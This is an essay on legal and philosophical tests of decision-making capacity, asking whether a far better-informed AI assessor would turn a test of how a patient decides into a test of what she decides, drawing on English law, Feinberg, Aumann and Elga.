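# Whether a vastly better-informed assessor turns a test of how people decide into a test of what they decide

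## Three ways of judging whether a person can decide

Decision-making capacity is the ability to make a particular decision that other people must then respect. The question comes up most often in medicine, when a patient refuses a treatment that the doctors think necessary, but also over wills, contracts and sexual relationships. In many Western countries, the law presumes that an adult has capacity unless someone shows otherwise. Some writers say "competence" instead. Attempts to reserve one word for doctors' findings and the other for judges' fail in practice, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity*, so it is simplest to use them as synonyms.

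If a doctor wrongly finds that a badly confused patient has capacity, the patient goes without the protection she needs. Denying capacity to someone who has it takes away her power to run her own life.

The assessor is the clinician, court or AI system that judges whether a person has the capacity to decide, and the chooser is the person whose decision is in question. Until now, assessors have been human. A doctor knows more medicine than a patient but isn't much better at foreseeing how the patient's life will go. A superintelligent AI system, far more capable than any human, might be much better at this. In an imaginary case, Mara, who is 58, refuses a safe neural treatment that an AI system is 99.9% sure would spare her decades of mental decline. She has listened to this and still refuses because she wants to stay as she is. Whether she has capacity depends on what an assessor ought to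 look at, and lawyers have worked with three answers.

### Status, outcome and function

The Law Commission's *Mentally Incapacitated Adults and Decision Making* (1991), a consultation paper from the body that recommends law reform in England and Wales, describes three tests. Under a status test, the assessor considers only whether the person belongs to a certain category, such as an age group or a diagnosis. The voting age is a status test. Another would be a rule that no patient on a long-stay geriatric ward can make a will, which the Commission thought a gross oversimplification. Under an outcome test, the assessor judges the decision itself, and a decision that conflicts with the assessor's values or with conventional wisdom is incompetent by definition. Under a functional test, the assessor looks at how this person reaches this decision, checking whether they understand in general terms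 what they are deciding and what will probably follow, and whether they can communicate a choice.

The English case *Re C*, from the 1990s, shows how much the answers can differ. *Mental capacity* (2018), a review of the competing models from the Royal College of Psychiatrists, describes the case. C had chronic schizophrenia, believed that he was a world-class surgeon, and was a patient in a high-security hospital under the Mental Health Act. Surgeons proposed to amputate his leg, possibly to save his life. He refused and took antibiotics instead, which was riskier but worked. He then asked a court to forbid the surgeons to amputate if his condition got worse, saying that he would rather "die with two feet than live with one".

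C fails a status test, since he had the diagnosis and was in the hospital because of it. He also fails an outcome test. His recovery does not change this, because an assessor has to judge a refusal on the odds at the time. He passes a functional test, as the court found. He could understand and retain what the doctors told him, believe it, weigh it and reach a clear choice, and his delusion about his own surgical skill did not drive that choice.

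The outcome test is not always the stricter of the two. *Mental capacity* also describes a woman of 42 with severe depression who agreed to electroconvulsive therapy, which her doctors considered the best treatment for her. She agreed because she had heard that it might kill her and thought she deserved to die. An assessor who looked only at the outcome would have accepted her consent. Her doctors did not, and treated her under the Mental Health Act instead.

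Mara passes a status test because she has no diagnosis. She fails an outcome test as soon as the assessor is sure she is wrong. Nothing in her story so far suggests she would fail a functional test.

### The Mental Capacity Act

England and Wales adopted the functional test in the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which resulted from the Law Commission's *Mental Incapacity* project. Under the Act's opening principles, an assessor must presume capacity and must take all practicable steps to help a person decide before finding that they cannot. Section 1(4), the unwise-decision principle, forbids treating a person as unable to decide "merely because he makes an unwise decision". The government's *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* (2005) describe this more bluntly as a right to make "irrational or eccentric decisions" that others may think bad for the person making them.

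The word "merely" means that an assessor cannot go straight from "this is unwise" to "this person cannot decide", but can still treat an unwise decision as a reason to look harder, or as one piece of evidence among several. An American presidential commission had taken the same view in 1982. According to the Law Commission, it held that disagreement with a patient's decision should prompt an evaluation of capacity but not settle it. "Merely" leaves open how much weight an unwise decision can carry as evidence when the assessor is hardly ever wrong. The argument for collapse, meaning that the functional test comes to give the same verdicts as the outcome test, starts from this gap. It holds that continued disagreement with such an assessor would itself be evidence of faulty reasoning.

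Section 2(1) contains the test proper. A person lacks capacity if, when the decision has to be made, they are unable to make it for themselves and the cause is that their mind or brain is impaired or is not working as it should. It makes no difference whether the impairment is temporary or permanent. Section 3(1) then explains what inability means. A person is unable to decide if they cannot do any one of these things:

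- understand the information relevant to the decision
- retain it, if only for a short time
- use or weigh it in the course of deciding
- communicate the decision, by speech, sign language or any other means

Under section 3(4), the relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way, or of not deciding. So under the functional test, the chooser has to understand and weigh the harm in a choice. Courts have disagreed about whether that harm may also count against the chooser in some other way.

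The Supreme Court settled the order of the questions in *A Local Authority v JB* (2021), a case about whether an autistic man could decide to have sexual relations if he did not understand that the other person must consent. A court first asks whether the person is unable to make the decision. If so, it then asks whether an impairment causes the inability, and it must find a clear causal link. The order matters because an assessor who starts from a diagnosis looks for an inability that the diagnosis would explain, which brings back the status test. The court also tied section 1(4) to autonomy, saying that people with capacity may make unwise decisions, suffer the consequences and learn from them.

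Two features of this scheme help Mara. First, whoever denies her capacity must prove that she more probably than not lacks it, and the AI system's 99.9% is a probability about what the treatment would do for her, not about whether she can decide. Second, even if a court decided that she could not weigh the information, she would keep her decision unless an impairment of her mind or brain explained the failure, and her decline is still in the future. This second feature may protect her less than it seems to, because an assessor that could detect the earliest changes in a brain might find some impairment in a great many people of 58.

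### The four abilities, and what appreciation adds

American writers arrived at a similar test by another route. In 1977 Loren Roth, Alan Meisel and Charles Lidz listed five tests then in circulation, including whether the choice had a "reasonable" outcome, and compared the search for a single correct test to the search for the Holy Grail. In 1988 Paul Appelbaum and Thomas Grisso combined the various tests into four abilities, leaving out reasonable outcome, and required a patient to reach a certain standard in each.

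| Ability | How a clinician can check it | Nearest item in section 3(1) |
|---|---|---|
| Expressing a choice | Ask, then ask again some minutes later to see whether the answer holds | Communicate |
| Understanding | Have the patient repeat the information and put it in their own words | Understand, retain |
| Appreciation | See whether the patient accepts that they are ill and what this means for them | None of its own; partly "use or weigh" |
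| Reasoning | Ask which factors mattered most, and see whether the choice reflects them | Use or weigh |

The two schemes differ most on appreciation. Understanding means grasping the facts, and appreciation means also believing that they apply to oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an elderly woman with gangrenous feet who could repeat back to her surgeons that they wanted to amputate and that they thought she might die otherwise. But she also talked about what she would do once her feet had healed. She understood what they had told her but did not believe it was true of her. C, by contrast, accepted that his leg might kill him and preferred the risk. Disbelief alone does not settle the matter. A Christian Scientist who thinks that only prayer heals also rejects the doctor's account, and clinicians have to distinguish such a doctrine from a loss of contact with reality.

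The court in *Re C* had made belief part of the test. The drafters of the English Act left it out as a separate requirement and relied on the phrase "use or weigh" to cover people whose understanding does not guide their decisions, for example because of a compulsion.

Some philosophers set a more demanding standard for appreciation. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, for example, include a sense of what it would be like to live through each possible future. Mara would have trouble with that because she has never lived with serious mental decline, and an AI system might well raise this as an objection. But most people would have the same trouble. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people are poor at predicting how future states will feel, so a test that required this skill would disqualify a large share of adults. Writers on capacity generally consider that enough reason to reject a proposed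 test, because a workable one has to leave most ordinary adults in charge of most of their decisions.

The Law Commission warned of a different danger in testing a patient's reasoning. A doctor could easily find a patient incompetent because the doctor did not accept that the patient's values, or the risks they would accept, could rationally settle the matter. The patient would then lose the freedom to act irrationally, even if they knew what they were doing and why. The "use or weigh" test has the same weakness, and *Mental capacity* calls it the Achilles heel of the Act.

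### Why lawmakers rejected the outcome test

The Law Commission wrote in its final report in 1995 that the outcome test "penalises individuality and demands conformity at the expense of personal autonomy". Under such a test, a person's decision stands only if the assessor approves of it, so the result is the same as if the assessor had decided alone.

A second objection was that assessors may be biased. The Commission's 1991 paper cites research from the United States and Australia suggesting that doctors lean towards treatment, and so tend to find cooperative patients competent and uncooperative ones incompetent. They set a low standard for a patient who accepts a treatment with good odds and a high one for a patient who refuses it. An outcome test would turn this habit into a rule. A sufficiently accurate and impartial assessor might escape this objection, but the first objection, that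 the chooser never settles anything, applies however good the assessor is.

Some people think outcomes should still count. The philosophers Charles Culver and Bernard Gert discuss a severely depressed patient who refuses electroconvulsive therapy out of terror, although she has had it before and it helped. Her refusal fits what she now cares about most, so it passes a test of process. Culver and Gert would still call her incompetent, by the standard of what most reasonable people would judge. Their critics reply that this standard imposes majority values on people with unusual ones. Ian Kennedy and Andrew Grubb held that the outcome of a decision is one possible way of demonstrating capacity, not a definition of it. The word "merely" is consistent with this more modest role for outcomes.

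### The United Nations committee's objection to all three

The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the convention of the same name, makes a more radical criticism. Its *General comment No. 1* (2014) separates mental capacity, a person's decision-making skills, from legal capacity, the standing to hold and exercise rights. Skills vary from person to person, but the committee reads Article 12 of the Convention as giving everyone equal legal capacity, which no shortfall in skill can justify taking away. The status test takes it away because of a diagnosis, the outcome test because a decision has bad consequences, and the functional test because the person's skills seem deficient.

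The committee objects to the functional test because states apply it in a discriminatory way to people with disabilities, and because assessors who use it presume that they can accurately assess the inner workings of another person's mind. The first objection has some force against the English Act, under which two people may weigh the same information equally badly but only the one with an impairment can lose the right to decide. Better technology might resolve the second objection, since an AI system could perhaps read a person's reasoning far more reliably than a psychiatrist can. But the committee's main claim is that even a perfect measurement of someone's decision-making skills would not justify overriding their decisions, and that the state's duty is to support people in deciding and to respect their will and preferences.

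English courts have not adopted this position. In *JB* the UK Supreme Court rejected an argument based on Article 12. It held that there was no separate standard for people with disabilities, and noted that it does not examine breaches of treaties that Parliament has not made part of domestic law.

### Soft and hard paternalism

Paternalism is interference with a person for that person's own good. Philosophers call it soft when it is limited to choices that are not voluntary or competent enough, and hard when it extends to choices that are both voluntary and competent enough. Most people who object to hard paternalism accept the soft kind. Stopping a delirious person from pulling out a drip hardly seems to override their will.

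A voluntary choice requires more than capacity, since a capable person may be misinformed or under threat. But once the chooser has the facts and nobody is coercing them, only capacity remains to be settled, and the law requires a yes or a no. A person who has capacity makes their own decision, however foolish. If they lack it, somebody else decides in their best interests and, under section 4 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, must consider their wishes, feelings, beliefs and values.

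For C, this meant that the same amputation would have been hard paternalism if he had capacity and soft paternalism if he lacked it. The same is true of Mara. If she can decide, treating her against her will is hard paternalism, and unlawful. If the assessor finds that she cannot, the treatment may go ahead as protection for someone unable to protect herself. An assessor that found incapacity in every seriously harmful choice could therefore practise hard paternalism throughout while sincerely describing each case as soft paternalism.

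## The argument that disagreement proves faulty reasoning

Mara's case leaves out most of what usually makes people side with a patient against a doctor. The treatment is safe, and the AI system gains nothing if she accepts it. The system has explained its forecast of her decline to her over several long conversations. She believes the forecast and can repeat it accurately, but she does not want a treatment that alters her brain. The system has objected that the decline will change her far more than the treatment would. Mara answers that growing old is part of the life she has, and that she does not want to swap that life for an engineered one.

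When a patient disagrees with a human doctor, the doctor may be wrong. A system that gives its answer a 99.9% probability, and whose past probabilities have roughly matched how often it was right, is very unlikely to be wrong. Many people would conclude that the mistake must be Mara's, and that such a large mistake must come from a fault in her thinking.

### Feinberg's presumption

The idea that a choice can be bad enough to cast doubt on the chooser owes a good deal to the American philosopher Joel Feinberg, who opposed hard paternalism. In *Legal Paternalism*, Feinberg (1971) argued that when adults would harm no one but themselves, the state may stop them only if their choice is substantially nonvoluntary, or for as long as it takes to find out whether it is.

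The article, which Feinberg reprinted in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, borrows an example from John Stuart Mill. An officer sees a man about to cross an unsafe bridge and has no time to warn him. The officer may pull him back, since the man almost certainly does not want to fall into the river. Feinberg added a man who is about to chop off his own hand with an axe. A policeman may use force to stop him because of the presumption that nobody would do this voluntarily, but evidence can rebut that presumption. A tribunal would have to find out whether the choice was the man's own, and would have no right to judge whether it was wise. If he turned out to be calm, competent and free, he would be allowed to cut off his hand.

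Feinberg later grew more cautious about this presumption. In 1971 he wrote that the man would have to prove his competence, though he wondered at once whether this was too much to ask. The same article treats every wish to commit suicide as nonvoluntary until someone shows otherwise. Feinberg (1986), in *Harm to Self*, placed no burden of proof on the man and thought that people's motives for suicide were too varied to support any presumption. He now found only a few clear cases: some forms of self-mutilation that psychiatrists associate with psychosis, and acts that people usually commit by mistake, such as putting arsenic on their eggs.

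The presumption applies to so few acts because it is statistical. It holds only for acts that people rarely choose voluntarily and relatively often choose nonvoluntarily. An act can be extremely harmful without meeting that description.

Feinberg tested the limits of the idea by imagining a doctor who refuses to prescribe a harmful drug to a patient named Roe. If Roe insists that the drug is harmless, Feinberg considers his choice substantially nonvoluntary, because Roe doesn't mean to take something harmful. If Roe says he wants the harm, his request is odd enough to raise a presumption that he is impaired, but he may go ahead if nobody can find further evidence of impairment. If Roe accepts that the drug will probably harm him but says the pleasure is worth it, Feinberg would have the state leave him alone, unless the bargain was grotesque, such as an hour of mild euphoria followed by an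 immediate and violently painful death.

Mara most resembles the Roe who accepts the harm and cares more about something else. She would be in a weaker position if she disputed the forecast. In *Harm to Self*, Feinberg argued that a choice is nonvoluntary if it rests on a factual mistake that the person clings to against nearly certain knowledge, even out of stubbornness. He made an exception for a maverick biochemist whose own experiments contradict the government laboratory's, but only because nobody knows for sure in that case. A system that is right 999 times in 1,000 would leave few such exceptions, so people who reject its account of the facts might well lose the protection Feinberg gives to voluntary choices. The argument for collapse must also cover people like Mara, who accept the facts.

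Feinberg gave several reasons to doubt that disagreement proves faulty reasoning. In a footnote to the 1971 article, he observed that perfectly rational people can have desires that other perfectly rational people find unreasonable, so one unreasonable desire is not strong evidence of general irrationality. In 1986 he added that it would be circular for an assessor to infer an illness from the choice and then use the illness to show that the choice is nonvoluntary. There must be other evidence of the illness. He also thought that a person could help to rebut the presumption that a choice is nonvoluntary by offering a reason for it, as Mara has. Even a bad reason could help if it made the choice more intelligible.

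### The argument step by step

The argument for collapse turns Feinberg's rebuttable presumption into something closer to a proof:

1. The assessor is almost certain that the choice will seriously harm the chooser.
2. The chooser has the relevant information, including the assessor's forecast and the grounds for it.
3. A person who reasoned soundly from that information would not make this choice.
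4. So the chooser's reasoning is faulty.
5. A person whose reasoning about a decision is faulty lacks the capacity to make it.

If the argument is sound, Mara lacks capacity. So does anyone else who makes a seriously harmful choice against such an assessor's advice, because the argument doesn't depend on anything specific to Mara.

Premise 1 assumes that the assessor knows what harm is, and philosophers disagree about that. *The Nature of Harm*, by Schantz and Fox, compares several theories. On Feinberg's, a person is harmed when they end up worse off than they would otherwise have been. On Seana Shiffrin's, harm is a mismatch between a person's condition and their will, and Schantz and Fox conclude that an outcome somebody wills cannot then harm them. If harm depends on the chooser's will, an assessor cannot cite it against them as an external fact. The argument is strongest if harm means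 a prudential mistake, meaning a choice that makes the chooser's own life go worse, judged by what they would themselves find good in living it. The AI system's 99.9% covers only the decline, not whether refusing is a prudential mistake for someone with Mara's wishes, but we can assume for now that it is.

Premise 2 rules out ignorance. If Mara hadn't heard the forecast, telling her would be the remedy. But a person can have a forecast and be unable to check it, which is one of several reasons someone might reason soundly and still disagree.

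Premise 5 is too strong, because everyone reasons imperfectly. *The ability to value*, a paper that proposes an extra criterion for capacity, notes that most people are bad at understanding and applying information about risk. It would deny capacity only where the impairment is substantial and results from impaired functioning of the brain or mind. The argument therefore has to establish a serious fault with that kind of cause, and a harmful choice does not reveal what caused it.

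That leaves premise 3, that a sound reasoner would not choose this. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* distinguishes how a person reaches a decision from the consequences of acting on it. Only premise 3 connects premise 1, which is about the consequences of Mara's decision, to the conclusion in line 4, which is about how she reached it.

On a strict reading, the premise is that no sound reasoner would ever make such a choice, and it follows that Mara's reasoning is faulty. But it is hard to see how anyone could know that the premise is true. Feinberg allowed that a calm, informed and competent adult might choose any kind of act, including chopping off a hand. On a looser reading, sound reasoners would almost never make such a choice. This is easier to believe, but the conclusion no longer follows. Any given ticket in a fair lottery will almost certainly lose, yet a win alone does not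 show that the lottery was rigged. To infer rigging, someone would need to know how common it is and how likely a rigged draw would be to produce this winner. To infer a fault from a refusal, an assessor likewise needs to know how common such faults are and how likely they are to lead to that refusal.

### Collapse by definition, in practice and by evidence

Collapse could come about by definition, in practice or by evidence, and an objection to one of these may leave the others standing.

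If good outcomes are part of what "sound reasoning" means, premise 3 is true by definition, and a test of how people decide collapses into a test of what they decide. Most writers on capacity use a narrower idea, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls internal rationality. It requires that a person's relevant beliefs and values be consistent, and that they can rank their aims, update the ranking as circumstances change, and recognise which option serves those aims best. A long-term dialysis patient who cannot have a transplant and prefers death to a life she finds unbearable can meet all these requirements. Culver and Gert appeal to what most reasonable people would judge, which widens the idea of rationality to include the outcome.

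Anyone may define "sound" more widely, but we learn nothing new about Mara's thinking by doing so. The wider definition also defeats the purpose of soft paternalism. In *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Arneson says that someone could redefine a perfectly voluntary choice so that no such choice ever went against a person's true good, but that this would trivialise the soft paternalist's claim to be defending self-determination. Arneson thinks hard paternalism is sometimes right, so he has no stake in protecting the distinction between hard and soft paternalism. He would rather argue for overruling some voluntary choices than pretend they were not voluntary.

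Collapse in practice happens when the two tests stay separate on paper but assessors who know the outcome read faults into the reasoning. Experiments provide evidence that people do this. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) described medical decisions and gambles that others had made under uncertainty, and told participants how each had turned out. The participants knew that they had all the relevant information available to the person deciding, so the outcome should not have affected how they judged the thinking. They still rated the thinking better when the outcome was good. One of these experiments had only 20 participants, but Aiyer and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated it with 692 and found a bias in the same direction.

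An official who receives a near-certain forecast before interviewing Mara is in much the same position as those participants, except that the outcome has not happened yet. One remedy would be to assess her reasoning before seeing the forecast, but an official who does not know the forecast cannot check whether she has understood it.

Collapse by evidence is the most interesting version because it doesn't change what either test means and doesn't depend on bias. The functional test still concerns how people decide, but a seriously harmful choice is such strong evidence of a fault in that process that both tests give the same verdict. *Harmful Choices, the Case of C, and Decision-Making Competence* (Pickering and colleagues, 2021) defends a similar but more moderate view. (Its C is a woman who refused dialysis, not the man with the gangrenous leg.) The paper argues that when a decision appears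 seriously harmful to the person making it, assessors should in some cases find that person incapable of making it. Schantz and Fox describe the paper's position as the claim that the harmfulness of a choice provides evidence against the chooser's competence. This is much weaker than full collapse, which requires the evidence to be decisive every time.

*Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?*, a systematic review, counts Feinberg among the "externalists", who think that competence depends partly on factors outside a person's abilities. This fits his view that riskier choices need to be more voluntary. But Feinberg would not raise the standard just because the chooser's goal seemed not worth the risk, since he thought this would replace the chooser's judgement of what is worthwhile with the assessor's. His view therefore gives little support to the claim that a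 harmful choice is enough to show incompetence.

### How much a harmful refusal reveals

The strength of the evidence depends on numbers that nobody has measured for a case like Mara's. The figures below are invented to show how the argument works.

Suppose 1,000 people face a decision about treatment, and 50 of them (5%) reason faultily. Of these 50, 30 (60%) make a harmful refusal, as do 95 (10%) of the 950 who reason soundly. An assessor that detects harm perfectly will pick out exactly these 125 people. Since 30 of the 125 reason faultily, the chance that a person picked out reasons faultily is 24%.

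The harmful refusal is real evidence. It raises the chance of faulty reasoning from 5% to 24%, because faulty reasoners are six times as likely to refuse harmfully. But there are 19 times as many sound reasoners to begin with, and most of the harmful refusals come from them. In terms of odds, the calculation is

odds after the refusal = odds before it × (rate among faulty reasoners ÷ rate among sound reasoners)

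which here gives 5/95 × 60/10, or 30 to 95.

A less capable assessor, perhaps a human doctor, will miss some harms and imagine others. Suppose the doctor raises the alarm at 80% of harmful refusals and 20% of harmless ones, and that 30% of the people in each group make a harmless refusal. Among the faulty reasoners, the doctor raises the alarm at 24 of the 30 harmful refusals and 3 of the 15 harmless ones. Among the sound reasoners, the doctor raises it at 76 of the 95 harmful refusals and 57 of the 285 harmless ones. Faulty reasoners therefore account for 27 of the 160 alarms, or about 17%.

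| Assessor | Sound reasoners who refuse harmfully | Faulty reasoners picked out | Sound reasoners picked out | Chance of faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallible | 10% | 27 | 133 | 17% |
| Perfect | 10% | 30 | 95 | 24% |
| Perfect | 0.1% | 30 | about 1 | 97% |

Replacing a fairly unreliable judge of harm with a perfect one raises the chance of faulty reasoning by only seven percentage points. The AI system in Mara's case is 99.9% sure rather than certain, which lowers the 24% by about 0.02 percentage points, so making the system better at predicting harm would change almost nothing.

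In the last row, the assessor is still perfect, but sound reasoners refuse harmfully only once in 1,000 times. The chance of faulty reasoning is then 97%. That low rate is premise 3 in statistical form, and the argument depends almost entirely on it. With the other figures unchanged, a fault is more likely than not, the standard of proof in the English Act, only if sound reasoners refuse harmfully less than about 3.2% of the time. For the assessor to be as sure of the fault as of the harm, the rate would have to be about three in 100,000.

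A defender of the argument can reply that 10% is far too high for people in Mara's situation, because a sound reasoner who had heard the system's evidence and discussed it at length would surely have changed her mind. This is a fair point, but persuasion helps the argument only if it wins over a larger share of sound reasoners than of faulty ones. If the conversations win over half of the harmful refusers in each group, then 15 faulty and 47.5 sound reasoners remain, on average, and the chance that a remaining harmful refuser reasons faultily is still 24%. If they win over nine in ten of the sound refusers and none of the faulty ones, the chance rises to 76%. So the defender needs to know that explanations rarely move faulty reasoners and usually move sound ones, even when the disagreement is about what matters in a life.

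The chance that a harmful refusal comes from faulty reasoning also depends on how common faulty reasoning is among the patients being assessed. On a hospital ward where half of the patients reason faultily, the chance would be 86% rather than 24%. But an assessor who relied on this would be judging patients largely by their group, which comes close to the old status test. In any case, Mara has no diagnosis and is not on such a ward.

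Premise 3 would also be difficult to establish. To measure how often sound reasoners make harmful refusals, researchers would first have to identify the sound reasoners. They could not do this by looking at who had refused harmfully, because that would be the circular reasoning Feinberg warned about. They would need a functional test, which judges how people decide without relying on what they decide. Evidence from outcomes could supplement such a test but could not replace it from the start.

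### Inspecting the reasoning directly

So far the assessor has had to guess at Mara's reasoning from her choice. A vastly better-informed assessor might not have to. It could ask her hundreds of well-chosen questions, compare her answers with what she said years ago, and check whether her refusal changes when someone describes the same facts differently. It might even be able to follow her reasoning in her brain.

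This would alter the value of the outcome as evidence, because of a relation that statisticians and philosophers call screening off. Hans Reichenbach used it in 1956 in his work on common causes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle*. If two events tend to occur together because they share a cause, the correlation between them disappears once that cause is held fixed. The Alignment Forum's entry on *screening off evidence* applies the same idea to a hypothesis A and two pieces of evidence, B and C. B screens off C from A if

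P(A | B and C) = P(A | B)

so that anyone who already knows B learns nothing more about A from C. A limp is evidence of a broken leg, for example. Once a clear X-ray shows that the bone is intact, the limp tells the doctor nothing more about whether the leg is broken.

In Mara's case, A is the hypothesis that her reasoning is faulty, B is a full inspection of that reasoning, and C is the fact that her choice will harm her. If the inspection is complete and finds no fault, the assessor can no longer treat the harm as evidence of one. The harm may still be terrible, and it may have been an excellent reason to inspect her reasoning. Feinberg's policeman had a similar reason to take hold of the axe.

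An actual inspection of people's reasoning would be incomplete, so a harmful choice should still make the assessor a little more suspicious that the reasoning was faulty. Suppose that in the population of 1,000 the inspection misses 10% of faulty reasoners and wrongly finds fault with 5% of sound ones, and that these rates are the same whether or not the person's choice is harmful. About 0.6% of all the people it clears reason faultily, compared with 3.2% of those it clears who made a harmful refusal. If the inspection missed only one faulty reasoner in 1,000, the figure for harmful refusers would fall to about 0.03%.

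A defender of the argument could object that predicting harm and understanding a person's reasoning are different skills, so a system might be superb at forecasting the course of a disease and no better than a psychiatrist at following a person's reasons. That is possible, but such a system would have to infer faulty reasoning from outcomes, and the calculations above show how little its forecasting skill would help. To be nearly certain that Mara's reasoning is faulty, it would need to know a great deal about how people reason, and that knowledge would also let it examine her reasoning directly. Close examination would find some flaw in almost anyone's reasoning, so the assessor would still need a threshold for how serious a flaw has to be.

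Superior knowledge could therefore make the functional test more accurate without turning it into an outcome test. Suppose an assessor that is perfect at both tasks examines the same 1,000 people. The 125 people whose refusals will harm them fail the outcome test. The 50 who reason faultily fail the functional test, assuming that their faults are serious enough and have the right cause. Only 30 people fail both. The results differ for 115 people: 95 sound reasoners whose refusals will harm them, and 20 faulty reasoners who make no harmful refusal. The depressed woman who agreed to electroconvulsive therapy because she hoped to die belongs with those 20. A better assessor would find people like her, whom a careless one would miss because nothing about their choices looks wrong.

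If the inspection finds no serious fault in how Mara reached her decision, she is one of the 95. An assessor that still wanted to treat her would have to admit to overruling someone able to decide.

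## How a person can reason well and still disagree with a better-informed adviser

The argument for collapse works only if people who reason soundly almost always agree with the assessor after hearing the assessor's evidence. A famous theorem appears to prove something close to this. If it did, nobody would need to measure how often people who reason soundly refuse treatment.

### Aumann's agreement theorem

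Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, considered two people who start with the same priors, the probabilities they would assign before receiving any private information. They then learn different things, and each reaches a posterior, or revised probability, for some event. Aumann proved that if these posteriors are common knowledge, they must be equal. Common knowledge means that both people know the posteriors, both know that they both know them, and so on without end.

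In Aumann's example, two people have a coin of unknown bias and treat every degree of bias as equally likely. Each tosses it once in private. The one who sees heads puts the probability of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the one who sees tails puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these figures, each can work out what the other saw. Both now know of one head and one tail, so both move to 1/2.

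To prove this, let P be the most specific event that is common knowledge between them. P divides exactly into the situations the first person might be in, and in each of these she gives the event A the same probability, q₁. So the probability of A given P is also q₁. P also divides exactly into the situations the second person might be in, so by the same reasoning the probability of A given P is q₂. Since they have the same priors, these probabilities are equal, and q₁ = q₂.

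The two people with the coin meet halfway because they have equally good evidence. Suppose instead that the second has tossed it 1,000 times and seen 333 heads, which also gives a posterior of 1/3. If each knows how many tosses the other made, they will agree on 335/1,003, or about 33.4%, and nearly all of the change will be in the estimate of the person with one toss. If the theorem applied to Mara, she would have to change her estimate in the same way.

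Common knowledge requires more than each person knowing the other's probability, however. Aumann described four equally likely states of the world, a, b, c and d, and an event that happens in a and d. The true state is a. One person can tell only that it is a or b, and gives the event a probability of 1/2. The other can tell only that it is not d, and gives it 1/3. Each can work out the other's figure, but the figures are not common knowledge, because the second person cannot rule out c, and in c the first would not know the second's figure. If the first person said "I know your figure", the second could rule out c and would move to 1/2.

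Aumann thought that two people would have common knowledge if they told each other their posteriors and trusted each other. Mara and the system have talked at length, but she cannot see inside it, so their conversations alone could not prove that 99.9% is its real conclusion rather than a figure meant to persuade her.

The person and the adviser may also have different priors. The economist John Harsanyi held that rational people with exactly the same information would always assign the same probabilities, which would make different priors a mistake. Aumann noticed that his theorem might count against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions do disagree about probabilities. He did not think this settled the matter, because each person might suspect the other of a systematic bias. The proof also assumes that both people revise their probabilities perfectly and that this too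 is common knowledge, but no human being revises probabilities perfectly.

If two people keep disagreeing, at least one of the theorem's conditions is missing, but the theorem doesn't show which. It could be the chooser's reasoning, the adviser's reasoning, trust, or the priors. The theorem also applies only to the probabilities of events. Mara accepts the system's forecast, but two people can agree on every probability and still want different things.

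### Deferring to an expert

Most people follow good advice without anything like common knowledge. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, gives the example of a weather forecaster. To treat her as an expert is to adopt her probabilities:

P(rain | the forecaster's probability of rain is x) = x

This requires trust in her information and also in her judgement, meaning the way she draws conclusions from it. A drunk forecaster may have all the data and judge it badly. A sober one may not know that someone has been secretly seeding the clouds. In the second case, Elga would adopt the probability that she would give if she knew about the seeding. He calls an adviser "a guru" when someone defers to her in this way:

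P(rain | the forecaster has probabilities P′) = P′(rain | X)

where X is whatever the listener knows and she does not.

Elga thinks that complete deference is rarely reasonable. If his forecaster were confident that it would rain eggplants, he would conclude that she was crazy. Even a perfect adviser would not deserve absolute trust, because people can be wrong about who is a good adviser. Suppose Mara is 95% sure that the system's record is genuine, and would put the chance of her decline at 50% without the system. Her probability should then be about 97% rather than the system's 99.9%, and a much lower one would be hard to defend.

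Elga also has a rule for partial deference. When people discover a disagreement, their confidence that they are right should match what they would have expected before thinking the question through. If Mara would have expected the system to be right in 99 out of 100 disagreements with her about how brains age, she should give her own view a 1% chance when they disagree. She cannot treat the disagreement itself as a sign that the system is unreliable. Otherwise, Elga argues, a person could become convinced that they judge horse races better than a friend just by disagreeing with the friend about many races, without ever learning which horse had won.

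If a dispute is about facts and the chooser has good grounds to trust the adviser, continuing to disagree does look like a mistake in reasoning. The argument that a test of how people decide becomes a test of what they decide is strongest in such cases.

Elga offers no general account of what counts as good grounds. The obvious evidence of reliability would be a record of forecasts that the chooser, or someone she trusts, can compare with what happened. Honesty needs separate evidence, because a system could forecast perfectly and still report its forecasts selectively. Mara would want to know who runs the system, what they would gain from her consent, and whether independent experts get the same answer.

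A record of this kind is much harder to find for questions about what matters in a life. Elga describes two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion. Ann considers Beth intelligent and well informed, but they have also disagreed about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants, and Ann thinks Beth was usually wrong. She therefore has no reason to expect Beth to be right about abortion. Mara might likewise trust the system about neurons but not about whether an altered life would be good for her. *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018) quotes a stronger view from Patrick Hurley, who thinks practically nobody is an authority on politics, morality or religion because the questions are so contested. That probably goes too far, since people can disagree fiercely about a question that some of them understand better than others. But Mara would still need a reason to think the system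 had that better understanding.

Mara could even defer to the system completely on matters of fact and still refuse the treatment. *Deference done better* defines deferring to someone as preferring to make any decision with their opinions instead of one's own, where opinions are probabilities. Mara can take all her probabilities from the system and combine them with her own view of what matters to reach her decision.

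### Five sources of disagreement

A chooser and an assessor may go on disagreeing for at least five reasons, and the functional test treats them differently.

| Source | How it might look in Mara's case | Does it count against her? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Nobody has told her how fast the decline will be | No; someone must first explain it to her |
| Evidence she cannot follow | She cannot check the model behind the forecast | No, if she grasps in general terms what will probably happen |
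| Reasonable mistrust | She has grounds to think that the system's owner is hiding something | Not by itself |
| Faulty inference | She accepts that brains like hers decline but concludes that hers will not | Only if she is unable to use or weigh the information, and an impairment is the cause |
| Different values | She accepts the forecast and cares more about staying as she is | No |

People disagree about how much a person must be able to follow. *Misaligned hope and conviction in health care* describes a "thin" view, on which patients need only understand the relevant statistics and separate facts, such as that an operation requires a general anaesthetic. Others require a fuller understanding. But if the standard required people to follow a superintelligent system's reasoning, no human would be able to make an important decision with its advice.

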